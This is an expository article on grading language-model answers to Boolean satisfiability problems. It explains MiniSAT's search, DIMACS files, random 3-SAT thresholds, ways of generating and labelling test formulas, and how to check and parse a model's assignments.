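# Checking Language-Model Answers to Satisfiability Problems with Exact Solvers such as MiniSAT

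## Satisfiability, exact solvers, and the difference between checking and solving

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list. Chip designers use it to check circuits, and theorists use it as a standard example of a hard problem. More recently, it has also been used to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can generate thousands of new problems, give them to a model, and check the answers with an exact solver such as MiniSAT, without a human grader.

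"Verified with MiniSAT" can mean two different operations, and a reader needs to know which one took place before judging a score. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary and a rough idea of what MiniSAT does.

### Formulas, assignments and the two questions

A variable, written x₁, x₂ and so on, is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₃ or ¬x₃ (read "not x₃"), which is true exactly when x₃ is false. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, and holds if at least one of them is true. A formula joins clauses with "and", written ∧, so all of them must hold. This form is called conjunctive normal form, or CNF. The restriction matters little because, if new variables may be added, any statement in true/false logic can be translated into a CNF formula that is only modestly longer and is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

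An assignment sets each variable to true or false. A satisfying assignment makes every clause true, and a formula is satisfiable if it has one.

The following formula comes from DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), which a research centre at Rutgers University drew up for a challenge comparing algorithms:

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Four variables give 2⁴ = 16 assignments, few enough to check by hand. The middle clause has a single literal, so x₄ must be true. Then ¬x₄ is false, so the first clause requires x₁ or x₃ to be true. If x₃ is true, the last clause requires x₂ to be true and x₁ can take either value, which gives two satisfying assignments. If x₃ is false, the last clause already holds, x₁ must be true, and x₂ can take either value, which gives two more. The formula is therefore satisfiable, with four satisfying assignments.

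Adding two clauses, (¬x₁) and (¬x₂), would rule out all four satisfying assignments. With x₁ false, x₃ must be true to satisfy the first clause, and x₂ must then be true to satisfy the original last clause. But (¬x₂) is satisfied only if x₂ is false, so the enlarged formula is unsatisfiable.

Researchers can ask a model the decision question, whether a formula is satisfiable, or the search question, which also requires a satisfying assignment if there is one. For the original three clauses, "satisfiable" is enough for the decision question, but an answer to the search question must include an assignment such as "x₁ and x₄ true, x₂ and x₃ false".

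### The DIMACS file

Solvers read formulas as plain text in the format that the 1993 document proposed. Nordström, in course notes on MiniSAT, calls it the de facto standard. The example formula looks like this:

```
c the example formula
p cnf 4 3
1 3 -4 0
4 0
2 -3 0
```

A line starting with "c" is a comment. The "p" line gives the type of problem, the number of variables (4) and the number of clauses (3). The clauses come next, where 3 stands for x₃, −3 for ¬x₃, and 0 marks the end of a clause.

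The original document let clauses run across line breaks. Its version of this example puts the second clause and half of the third on one line, and leaves off the last 0. Practice has since become stricter. Nordström's description has one clause per line, each ending in 0. The 2003 rules of the SAT Competition, a contest between solvers, required the closing 0 to be on the same line as its clause and barred any clause from containing both a variable and its negation. Scripts that generate test formulas should follow the stricter layout.

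DIMACS also suggested a format for a solver's output. A solution line contains 1 if the formula is satisfiable, 0 if it is unsatisfiable, or −1 if the solver reached no decision. Further lines give the assignment in the same signed numbers, so "v 4" sets x₄ to true and "v -3" sets x₃ to false. The −1 code matters when a solver runs under a time limit, because it may run out of time before reaching a decision.

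### How MiniSAT works

MiniSAT dates from 2003. Eén and Sörensson presented it in *An Extensible SAT-solver* as a minimal working example of the best techniques of the day, so that readers could build or adapt their own solver. The C++ code was under 600 lines, not counting comments. Biere (2022), who writes solvers himself, described the paper in a talk as a blueprint for high-performance solvers and noted the code's use in many industrial applications.

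The crudest exact method is to try every assignment. With 50 variables there are already about 10¹⁵ of them. MiniSAT also searches, but it skips most of the possibilities by working out what each choice forces and by recording why a line of search failed. Another three-clause formula, this time over five variables, is enough to show the steps:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅)

No clause here has just one literal, so no value is forced and the program has to choose one. Suppose it sets x₁ to true. The first clause still has two unassigned literals, so this forces nothing. The program then sets x₂ to true, which also forces nothing because x₂ occurs in none of the clauses. Next it sets x₃ to true. Now only x₄ can make the first clause true, so x₄ must be true, and the second clause forces x₅ to be true for the same reason. This step is called unit propagation. Whenever all but one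 of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. But with x₄ and x₅ both true, the third clause is false, which is called a conflict.

A simple backtracking program would undo the latest choice and try the opposite value. MiniSAT first traces the conflict to its causes. The third clause failed because x₄ and x₅ were both true. The value of x₅ followed from x₃, and the value of x₄ followed from x₁ and x₃ together. So x₁ and x₃ can never both be true, and MiniSAT adds that fact to the formula as a new clause, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃). This is called "learning" a clause, but it involves no machine learning, because the new clause follows logically from the old ones.

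The program then backtracks to the earliest point at which the new clause has exactly one open literal. That point is just after the choice of x₁, so the program also undoes the choice of x₂, which played no part in the conflict. The learnt clause now forces x₃ to be false. The program next sets x₂ and then x₄ to true, and the third clause forces x₅ to be false. Every variable now has a value and no clause has failed, so MiniSAT returns "satisfiable" along with the assignment.

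The same loop returns "unsatisfiable" when it reaches a conflict with no choices left to undo. For the five-clause formula from earlier, the program gets there without making any choices. The one-literal clauses fix x₄, x₁ and x₂, and propagation then leads to a contradiction over x₃.

Much of the engineering goes into choosing which variable to assign next. MiniSAT keeps an activity score for each variable, raises it whenever the variable appears in a newly learnt clause, and lets all the scores decay over time, so that the search concentrates on variables involved in recent conflicts. It also occasionally restarts the search and deletes learnt clauses that have not been useful. A bad rule of thumb for any of these steps can make the program very slow, but it cannot make a correctly written program return the wrong label.

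MiniSAT is exact, or "complete" in the terminology of Eén and Sörensson, in the sense that its search always ends with a correct answer. It returns "satisfiable" only when it has found an assignment that satisfies every clause. It returns "unsatisfiable" only when it reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guessed value. Because every learnt clause follows from the original formula, the original formula must then be contradictory too. The search always ends because a fixed set of variables allows only finitely many clauses, and MiniSAT restarts less and less often while keeping more and more learnt clauses, so some run eventually has enough time and enough learnt clauses to finish.

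An exact solver can take a long time to reach an answer. Eén and Sörensson ran MiniSAT on 177 problems, which they had already used to tune an earlier solver, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. MiniSAT solved 158, while two other leading solvers, BerkMin and zChaff, solved 157 and 147. The other 19 MiniSAT runs produced no label, and reaching the time limit is not evidence that a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

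The guarantee also covers only the algorithm, and any implementation of it may have bugs. The news log on the MiniSat website lists the withdrawal of version 1.13, an intermediate release that was apparently buggy, and a fix for a crash on the empty problem. Bugs like these seem unlikely to have spoiled many experiments, but they are why the guarantee is usually qualified to say that an exact solver, given enough time, always returns the right label unless the program has a bug.

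### Two jobs under one name

Suppose a model answers that the first example formula is satisfiable, with x₁ and x₂ false and x₃ and x₄ true. A researcher runs MiniSAT on the formula, gets "satisfiable", and marks the answer correct. The label is correct, but the assignment is wrong because the clause (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) fails when x₂ is false and x₃ is true. Running MiniSAT on the formula alone cannot reveal this error.

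In that run, MiniSAT worked as a solver. It took only the formula as input and found the label by searching. The researcher then compared that label with the model's. A checker takes both the formula and the model's assignment, reads the clauses once, and rejects the assignment if any clause has no true literal. It does no searching, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the file. A programmer can write a checker in a dozen lines, so there are far fewer places for bugs than in a solver.

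The two tools also do different jobs, and confusing them leads to mistakes. A checker's rejection shows only that this assignment fails, not that the formula is unsatisfiable. It is also a mistake to test a model's assignment by comparing it with the one MiniSAT prints. The example formula has four satisfying assignments, so that comparison would mark three of them as wrong.

MiniSAT can also check an assignment. Its interface accepts a list of "assumptions", which are literals that the program treats as true for one run. If a researcher passes in the language model's whole assignment this way, MiniSAT has no variables left to choose and only propagates. A negative result then means that the formula is "unsatisfiable under these assumptions", though another assignment may still satisfy it. A researcher who ran MiniSAT on every answer may therefore have been either checking or solving, and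 a paper's methods section should state which.

People who build solvers have long separated checking answers from finding them. The 2003 SAT Competition rules required entrants to print their output in a fixed format, partly inspired by the DIMACS format, so that the organisers could check the results.

A bare answer of "unsatisfiable" contains no assignment to test, so the researcher has to either rely on a solver's result or obtain a refutation, a step-by-step proof that a program can check.

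### Certificates, NP and NP-completeness

Complexity theory makes this asymmetry between "yes" and "no" precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, which is roughly what theorists mean by "fast". The class P contains the yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a polynomial-time checker can confirm. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate, with only one bit per variable no matter how long it took to find.

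Nothing comparable is known for a "no" answer. A list of all 2ⁿ assignments, each with a clause that it breaks, would prove a formula with n variables unsatisfiable, but the list quickly becomes too long to use as n grows. A refutation can be much shorter, but nobody has found a proof format that guarantees a short one for every unsatisfiable formula. Theorists have shown that some of the weaker formats need exponentially long refutations for certain formulas. The NP versus coNP question is whether any format has short refutations for all unsatisfiable formulas. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), an online list of open problems, still listed it as open in early December 2026.

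Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP has a fast translation into it. Stephen Cook proved this in 1971, and Leonid Levin did so independently soon after. Problems in NP include finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and tens of thousands more. A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

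Most theorists expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) described how Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogous statement about computing with addition and multiplication. Theorists have regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

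In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which means that older accounts of satisfiability need correcting where they say that every method takes exponential time in the worst case. Until recently, many theorists assumed this was unavoidable. The hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version with at most three literals per clause, and states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n·log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found. Both algorithms are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so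 they do not settle P versus NP.

They also change nothing for anyone running a solver. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. The theory concerns the worst formulas of each size, as the size grows without limit. Conversely, Fortnow writes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

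## Making the test formulas and labelling them with a solver

Most satisfiability tests for language models use formulas that a short program generates at random. The ratio of clauses to variables largely determines whether such a formula is satisfiable and how long a solver takes to solve it. To label the formulas, a researcher can run a solver on each one, build each one around a known solution, or edit formulas that already have a label. The choice affects which formulas end up in the test and what clues to the answer they contain.

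### Random 3-SAT and the clause ratio

The standard method gives every clause exactly three literals. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) describes a version in which the program picks three different variables for each clause, with all choices equally likely, and negates each one with probability one half. The program repeats this until it has m clauses over n variables, and the same clause may come up more than once. Some authors forbid repeats, which makes no difference to the threshold for large formulas but does matter for tiny ones, since three variables allow only eight different clauses.

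The clause ratio is α = m/n. Adding a clause can rule out satisfying assignments but can never create one, so formulas become less likely to be satisfiable as α rises. When n is large, the change is sudden. Nearly all formulas with α slightly below 4.267 appear to be satisfiable, and nearly all those with α slightly above it are unsatisfiable. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

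### The expected number of solutions

A short calculation shows why there has to be a transition. Fix one assignment and draw one random clause. The three variables can carry eight patterns of negation, and exactly one of them makes all three literals false. The assignment therefore satisfies the clause with probability 7/8, and it satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

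2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

A random 3-SAT formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses, a ratio of 4.3 clauses per variable, has an expected 1,024 × (7/8)⁴³ solutions, or about 3.3. With 110 clauses, the expected number is about 0.0004. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a formula has at least one solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, so fewer than one in 2,000 of the 110-clause formulas is satisfiable.

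The same argument puts an upper bound on the threshold. If m = αn, the expected number of satisfying assignments is (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows if 2 × (7/8)^α is below 1, or equivalently if α exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. Above this ratio, almost all large formulas must be unsatisfiable.

The bound is well above 4.267 because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which pull up the average. At 75 variables and 320 clauses, almost exactly the threshold ratio, the calculated average is about 10,000 solutions, yet many formulas have none.

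### What mathematicians have proved about the threshold

Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that there is a fixed threshold for each clause length, and they proved it for clauses of two literals, where the threshold is 1. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reviews the later work. Friedgut proved that the transition becomes sharp as n grows, but not that its location converges to a fixed value. About a decade ago, Ding, Sly and Sun proved the conjecture for all sufficiently long clauses, but not for clauses of three literals. Carenini proved it for every clause length from three upwards in 2026, and an internal OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) gives a further proof. It also shows that above the threshold even the best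 assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses, so large formulas there are almost never close to satisfiable.

The exact threshold for three literals per clause is still unproved. The figure of 4.267 comes from a statistical physics calculation that groups satisfying assignments into clusters and estimates how many clusters survive as clauses are added. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the threshold is at most 4.26678429403, which matches the physics prediction to many decimal places. The best lower bound that Vorobyev lists is 3.52, which came from analysing algorithms that find satisfying assignments. Experiments put the threshold near 4.26, and I know of no serious doubt about the prediction.

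All of this applies to large n. With few variables the transition is gradual, and the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable can be well away from 4.267. In the extreme case of three variables, each of the eight possible clauses rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight clauses. With 13 random clauses, a ratio of 4.33, about 86% of formulas are satisfiable.

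### Where solvers slow down

Solvers take longest near the threshold and less time on either side of it, which is called the "easy-hard-easy" pattern. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran MiniSAT 2.2 on random formulas with 75 variables and counted how often it had to choose a value for a variable. The median count was low at small ratios of clauses to variables, peaked near 4.26 and fell again at larger ones. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found a similar peak in MiniSAT's average running time.

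Formulas near the threshold take the solver longest, probably because solutions are scarce or absent and the solver often has to make many choices before it reaches a conflict. When there are fewer clauses, most choices can still lead to a solution, and when there are more, unit propagation reaches a conflict after only a few choices, so each dead end is short.

This pattern makes random 3-SAT attractive for testing language models. A researcher can hold the number of variables fixed, change only the clause-to-variable ratio, and see whether the ratios that are hard for a solver are also hard for the model.

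### Labelling random formulas with a solver

The simplest way to get labelled formulas is to generate them at random and run MiniSAT on each one. Zhang and colleagues generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. This method produces both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas without changing the random distribution.

Its weakness is that a model can guess the label from the ratio. All the formulas at ratio 3.5 turned out to be satisfiable, so a model could get every one right by always answering "satisfiable". Mixing ratios doesn't solve the problem, because a model could still count the clauses and guess.

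The same study also collected unsatisfiable formulas at low ratios, where the clause count suggests that a formula is satisfiable. It drew formulas at ratios between 3.5 and 4.0 and discarded those the solver found satisfiable, until it had 70 for each of thirteen sizes between 5 and 140 variables. This takes more computation as n grows, because unsatisfiable formulas become rarer below the threshold. Some of the formulas kept may also be unsatisfiable only because of a small group of conflicting clauses, which would make them easier to refute than their size suggests.

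### Planting a solution

A program can generate formulas that are certain to be satisfiable without running a solver. It picks a hidden assignment and then draws only clauses that this assignment satisfies. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a generator of this kind that also controls how many literals in each clause the hidden assignment makes true, so that the formulas resemble an existing benchmark. The generator's running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

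A formula made by planting is always satisfiable. It may have solutions other than the hidden assignment, so a model's answer can't be graded by whether it matches that assignment.

A subtler problem is that planted formulas differ from ordinary satisfiable ones. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) shows that the simplest planting method amounts to choosing uniformly at random among all pairs of a formula and one of its solutions. A formula with 100 solutions belongs to 100 such pairs, so it is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a formula with one.

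The signs of the literals also give information about the hidden assignment. Of the eight negation patterns for a clause, the hidden assignment satisfies seven, and each literal is true in four of those seven. Each literal is therefore true under the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. If x₅ appears mostly without negation, it is probably true in the hidden assignment, and with enough clauses, a majority count for each variable recovers much of the solution. Consistent with this, *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) observes that formulas planted in this way are often not difficult.

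*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* proposes removing the hint by hiding two assignments that give every variable opposite values. The program rejects any clause that either assignment breaks. Six negation patterns remain, and each literal agrees with the first assignment in exactly three of them, so the signs no longer favour either value. Another approach is to adjust how often clauses with different numbers of negated literals appear. *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing* (2020) uses planted formulas of this type that are hard for local search solvers, which start from a complete assignment and improve it by small changes. Planting can therefore make formulas easier or harder than random ones, depending on how the program draws the clauses.

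A test set can also consist only of satisfiable formulas without planting. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe such a procedure in *BeyondBench*, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems. It computes all solutions of each new problem, skips the problem if there are none, and accepts any solution as correct. Their satisfiability problems have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses, which is small enough to list every solution.

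### Building matched pairs by editing

To get both labels without the clue from the clause ratio, Zhang and colleagues made matched pairs, each consisting of two almost identical formulas with opposite labels. They started from the unsatisfiable low-ratio formulas and tried three edits in order:

1. flip one literal in a randomly chosen clause, for example from x to ¬x;
2. replace one literal with a literal of another variable;
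3. delete one clause.

They reran MiniSat after each edit and stopped as soon as it found the formula satisfiable. They report that this produced a satisfiable formula from every unsatisfiable one they had.

The five-clause formula from the previous section shows what the edits do:

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₂)

The formula is unsatisfiable. Changing the last clause from (¬x₂) to (x₂) makes it satisfiable, with x₁ false and the other variables true. Deleting that clause also makes it satisfiable. Replacing ¬x₂ with ¬x₃ leaves it unsatisfiable, because the first, second and fourth clauses together force x₃ to be true.

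Deletion leaves a cue to the label, because the satisfiable formula has one clause fewer than its unsatisfiable partner. The two clause-to-variable ratios differ by only 1/n, but the pattern can be obvious across a whole dataset. If a program uses exact ratios of 3.5, 3.6 and so on, its unsatisfiable formulas with 100 variables have 350, 360 or another multiple of 10 clauses, and their satisfiable partners have one fewer. A language model that sees one formula at a time is unlikely to detect this, but a classifier trained on many such pairs could learn the labels from the clause count alone.

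Deleting a clause is never necessary, because flipping one of its literals works whenever deletion does. Suppose that deleting a clause C from an unsatisfiable formula makes the rest satisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies the rest must make every literal in C false, since otherwise it would satisfy the original formula. Flipping any literal in C makes that literal true, so the same assignment satisfies the edited formula. If one flip fails, a program can try flipping a literal in another clause, which keeps the number of clauses fixed.

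Editing one clause can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable only if the formula is satisfiable without that clause. If a formula contains two separate contradictory groups of clauses, no edit to one clause can repair both. Such formulas should be common far above the threshold, so the method suits formulas that are only just unsatisfiable.

### Counting the solutions

A label doesn't show whether a satisfiable formula has one solution or thousands. A program called a model counter finds the exact number. "Model" here is the logic term for a satisfying assignment, not a language model.

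The basic method is to split on a variable, count the solutions with it true and with it false, and add the results. Whenever the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, the counter can handle each group separately and multiply. Take the five-variable formula from the explanation of MiniSAT:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ x₅) ∧ (¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅)

If x₃ is false, only the last clause remains to be satisfied. It allows three of the four combinations of x₄ and x₅, while x₁ and x₂ are free, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 solutions. If x₃ is true, then x₅ must be true, x₄ false and x₁ false, and only x₂ is free, which gives 2 more solutions, for a total of 14.

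Hazra and colleagues counted each formula's solutions with a program called D4 and divided the count by 2ⁿ to get what they call the satisfiability ratio, the probability that a randomly guessed assignment satisfies the formula. Here it is 14/32, or about 0.44. The measure is useful because two formulas with the same clause ratio can differ greatly in how many solutions they have, and most of the language models in the study did better on formulas with more solutions.

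Counting a formula's solutions is generally harder than deciding whether it has any, since the count also answers that question. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis also count solutions. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but calculated that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would still overtake the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

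### Size and memorisation

The formulas in these tests vary greatly in size. Hazra and colleagues used MiniSAT to label about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. A solver is convenient at that size but not necessary. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, so testing them all against 110 clauses takes at most about 113,000 clause checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A simple loop would label the formulas as well as MiniSAT does and would also count the solutions. With 75 variables there are about 4 × 10²² assignments, and an exact solver becomes necessary.

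Size also affects how well random generation protects against memorisation. Language models train on much of the public internet, so they may have seen the answers to a published test. A newly generated random formula is very unlikely to have appeared in the training data if it is large enough. With 10 variables there are 960 possible clauses and about 10⁷⁵ ways to choose 43 different ones. Many of these are the same formula with the variables renamed or their signs swapped, but counting those as one still leaves about 10⁶⁵.

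Very small formulas offer much less protection against memorisation. With three variables, there are 56 ways to choose five different three-literal clauses, and all 56 formulas are satisfiable. Srivastava and colleagues base their guarantee against memorisation on having more than 10¹⁵ possible problems per task, but the figure they give for satisfiability is only more than 10¹². Even a large total for the whole task can include very few different problems at the smallest sizes.

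## Checking an answer of "satisfiable"

A model that answers "satisfiable" and gives an assignment has supplied its own evidence, so a researcher can mark the answer without knowing the formula's label. The checker extracts the assignment from the reply, confirms that every variable has exactly one value, evaluates each clause, and accepts only if all the clauses hold. In pseudocode:

```
check(reply, clauses, n):
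    values = extract(reply)
    if extraction fails:                  return "unreadable"
    for v = 1 to n:
        if v has no value:                return "incomplete"
        if v has two different values:    return "contradictory"
    for each clause in clauses:
        if none of its literals is true:  return "wrong", clause
    return "correct"
```

Take this formula:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄)

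Suppose a model sets x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ and x₄ to false. The first clause holds because x₁ is true, the next two because x₂ is true, and the last because x₄ is false, so the checker accepts the answer. If the model had set x₄ to true instead, the first three clauses would still hold, but every literal in the last one would be false. The checker would then reject it and return that clause.

The clauses must come from the original file, not from the model's reply, because a model can miscopy a clause and then satisfy the miscopied version. An accepted assignment proves that the formula is satisfiable, so if the solver had labelled it "unsatisfiable", either the label is wrong or someone has mixed up the files.

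### What the check costs

A formula with 75 variables at a clause ratio of 4.26, near the threshold, has about 320 clauses and 960 literals, so the check takes at most 960 lookups. It usually takes fewer, because the checker can skip the rest of a clause once it finds a true literal. If the seven true-false patterns that satisfy a clause are equally common, a correct assignment needs about 500 lookups. Bad guesses take even less time, because the checker can stop at the first broken clause. A random assignment breaks one clause in eight on average, so the checker will usually find one among the first ten.

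A solver, by contrast, has to search among 2⁷⁵ possible assignments.

This step doesn't require a solver. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) calls the check "usually trivial". In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models rewrote parts of a solver, so the researchers had good reason to check its answers. They used a separate, simple evaluator to test every reported assignment against the original formula, and discarded any version of the solver that reported an assignment that didn't satisfy it.

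Grading the model's assignment by whether it matches the solver's rejects more correct answers when a formula has more solutions. A random formula with 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable has more than 20 million solutions on average, so a correct answer would almost never match the solver's, and the model would appear to do worst on the easiest formulas.

### Getting the assignment out of the reply

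Extracting the assignment from the model's answer is the only step that leaves room for judgement, and it depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked for "the value for each variable" but did not specify a notation. They also told the model to output only three items, the label and two counts of search steps, and then requested the values in a separate sentence. A model that followed the three-item limit literally would leave out the assignment.

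*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) asked for a dictionary that pairs each variable with its value. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates satisfiability tasks and checks the replies, asked for a string of bits whose length depends on the task. The string has one bit for the decision question, n bits for an assignment to n variables, or m bits for a subset of the m clauses. The model is asked to put the string on a last line beginning "Answer:", and the tool extracts it with a text pattern. The tool then checks the string against the formula using PySAT, a Python library of solvers, so any valid assignment counts.

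Here is the correct answer to the example in each format, along with the signed numbers that solvers print:

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free text (Zhang and colleagues) | x₁ and x₂ are true, the others false | The parser has to handle many wordings |
| Dictionary (Utsho and colleagues) | {1: true, 2: true, 3: false, 4: false} | A repeated variable can silently overwrite its earlier value |
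| Bit string (Zhao and colleagues) | 1100 | A slip in counting shifts the later values |
| Signed numbers | 1 2 -3 -4 0 | The model has to follow the sign convention |

A checker can easily reject a bit string of the wrong length, such as three or five bits for a formula with four variables. But a model that drops one bit and repeats another produces a string of the right length with some values in the wrong place, and the checker cannot distinguish this from bad reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that long strings may be difficult for smaller models, and they report separately how often each model followed the format. Their evaluation formulas have at most 16 variables, so an assignment needs at most 16 bits, but the strings for subsets of clauses have up to 64.

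With 75 variables, signed numbers are probably safer. Each value includes its variable's number, so a missing variable is easy to see, and a contradiction appears as a number and its negative, such as 3 and −3, in the same list.

Zhao and colleagues also decided against multiple choice, because a model given four candidate assignments can test each one against the clauses without having to find a solution itself.

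Whatever the format, the parser should read only the final answer. A reasoning trace often contains assignments that the model tried and abandoned, and a parser that takes the first match may extract one of those instead. The trace doesn't affect whether the assignment is valid, though SATBench, a set of satisfiability puzzles written in words, also uses a language model to judge the trace.

### Missing values

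Suppose a model sets x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false in the example, but doesn't mention x₄. The answer passes if the checker treats x₄ as false and fails if it treats x₄ as true, so the verdict depends on the checker's default rather than on what the model wrote. Programmers can easily introduce such a default by accident, because many programming languages let a lookup return "false" when it finds nothing.

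A solver can test whether a partial assignment can be completed. The researcher adds a one-literal clause for each value that the model gave, and runs MiniSAT on the enlarged formula. If the model has set x₁ to true, x₂ to false and x₃ to true, the file looks like this:

```
p cnf 4 7
1 -2 3 0
-1 2 4 0
2 -3 -4 0
-1 -2 -4 0
1 0
-2 0
3 0
```

None of the original clauses is false yet, but the second now requires x₄ to be true and the third requires it to be false. The partial assignment therefore has no valid completion, and MiniSAT returns "unsatisfiable". Passing the three values as assumptions gives the same result without changing the file. When a partial assignment can be completed, MiniSAT returns "satisfiable" and supplies the missing values.

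A partial answer that can be completed shouldn't normally get credit, because the solver supplies the missing values. Even a blank answer can be completed if the formula is satisfiable. The exception is an answer whose stated values already make every clause true. In the example, all four clauses hold when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₄ is false, whatever x₃ is, so a model might reasonably write "x₃ can be either". Accepting such answers seems fair if the researcher sets the rule in advance and applies it to every model.

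The completion test is more useful for finding where a model went wrong. The researcher can add the model's values one at a time, in the order the model chose them, and rerun the solver after each. In the example above, the formula is still satisfiable with x₁ set to true and x₂ to false. Setting x₃ to true makes it unsatisfiable, so that was the mistake.

### The validator of Utsho and colleagues

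Utsho and colleagues wrote checkers for nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Their satisfiability checker goes through each clause literal by literal and moves on to the next clause when it finds a true literal. It rejects the answer if it reaches a variable with no value or if a clause has no true literal.

They describe this as a check that the assignment is complete, but it can miss an unassigned variable because the checker leaves a clause once it finds a true literal. For example, an answer might set x₁ and x₂ to true and x₄ to false but omit x₃. The checker finds x₁ true in the first clause and x₂ true in the third, so it never looks up x₃, and the answer passes. If the first clause were written in the equivalent form (x₃ ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), the checker would look up x₃ first and fail the same answer.

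The flaw is minor, since an answer can pass only if its stated values satisfy every clause. But the verdict on an incomplete answer shouldn't depend on the order of the literals. The pseudocode above avoids this dependence by checking for missing values before evaluating any clause.

They tested six models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. For each puzzle, they used the same prompt template at every difficulty level. They recorded a "pass" for a valid answer, a "fail" for a readable answer that broke a constraint, and a "collapse" when the model produced no complete, readable answer within its output limit.

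On satisfiability, all six models solved levels 1 and 2. Most failed or collapsed from level 3 onwards, but GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6. Across all nine puzzles, GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%, while nearly half of Kimi K2's attempts collapsed.

These results are hard to compare with other work because the paper describes the levels only in general terms, such as "small search space", without giving the numbers of variables and clauses. The researchers also didn't raise the output budget for harder problems, so some of the collapses may only mean that a model reached its output limit. Stronger models have come out since, so the levels at which these six failed are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

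### Format errors and reasoning errors

Separating "fail" from "collapse" is still useful because unreadable and wrong answers have different causes. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) counted both as incorrect. It used 2-SAT formulas put into words. In 2-SAT, each clause has at most two literals, and fast algorithms exist for solving the problem.

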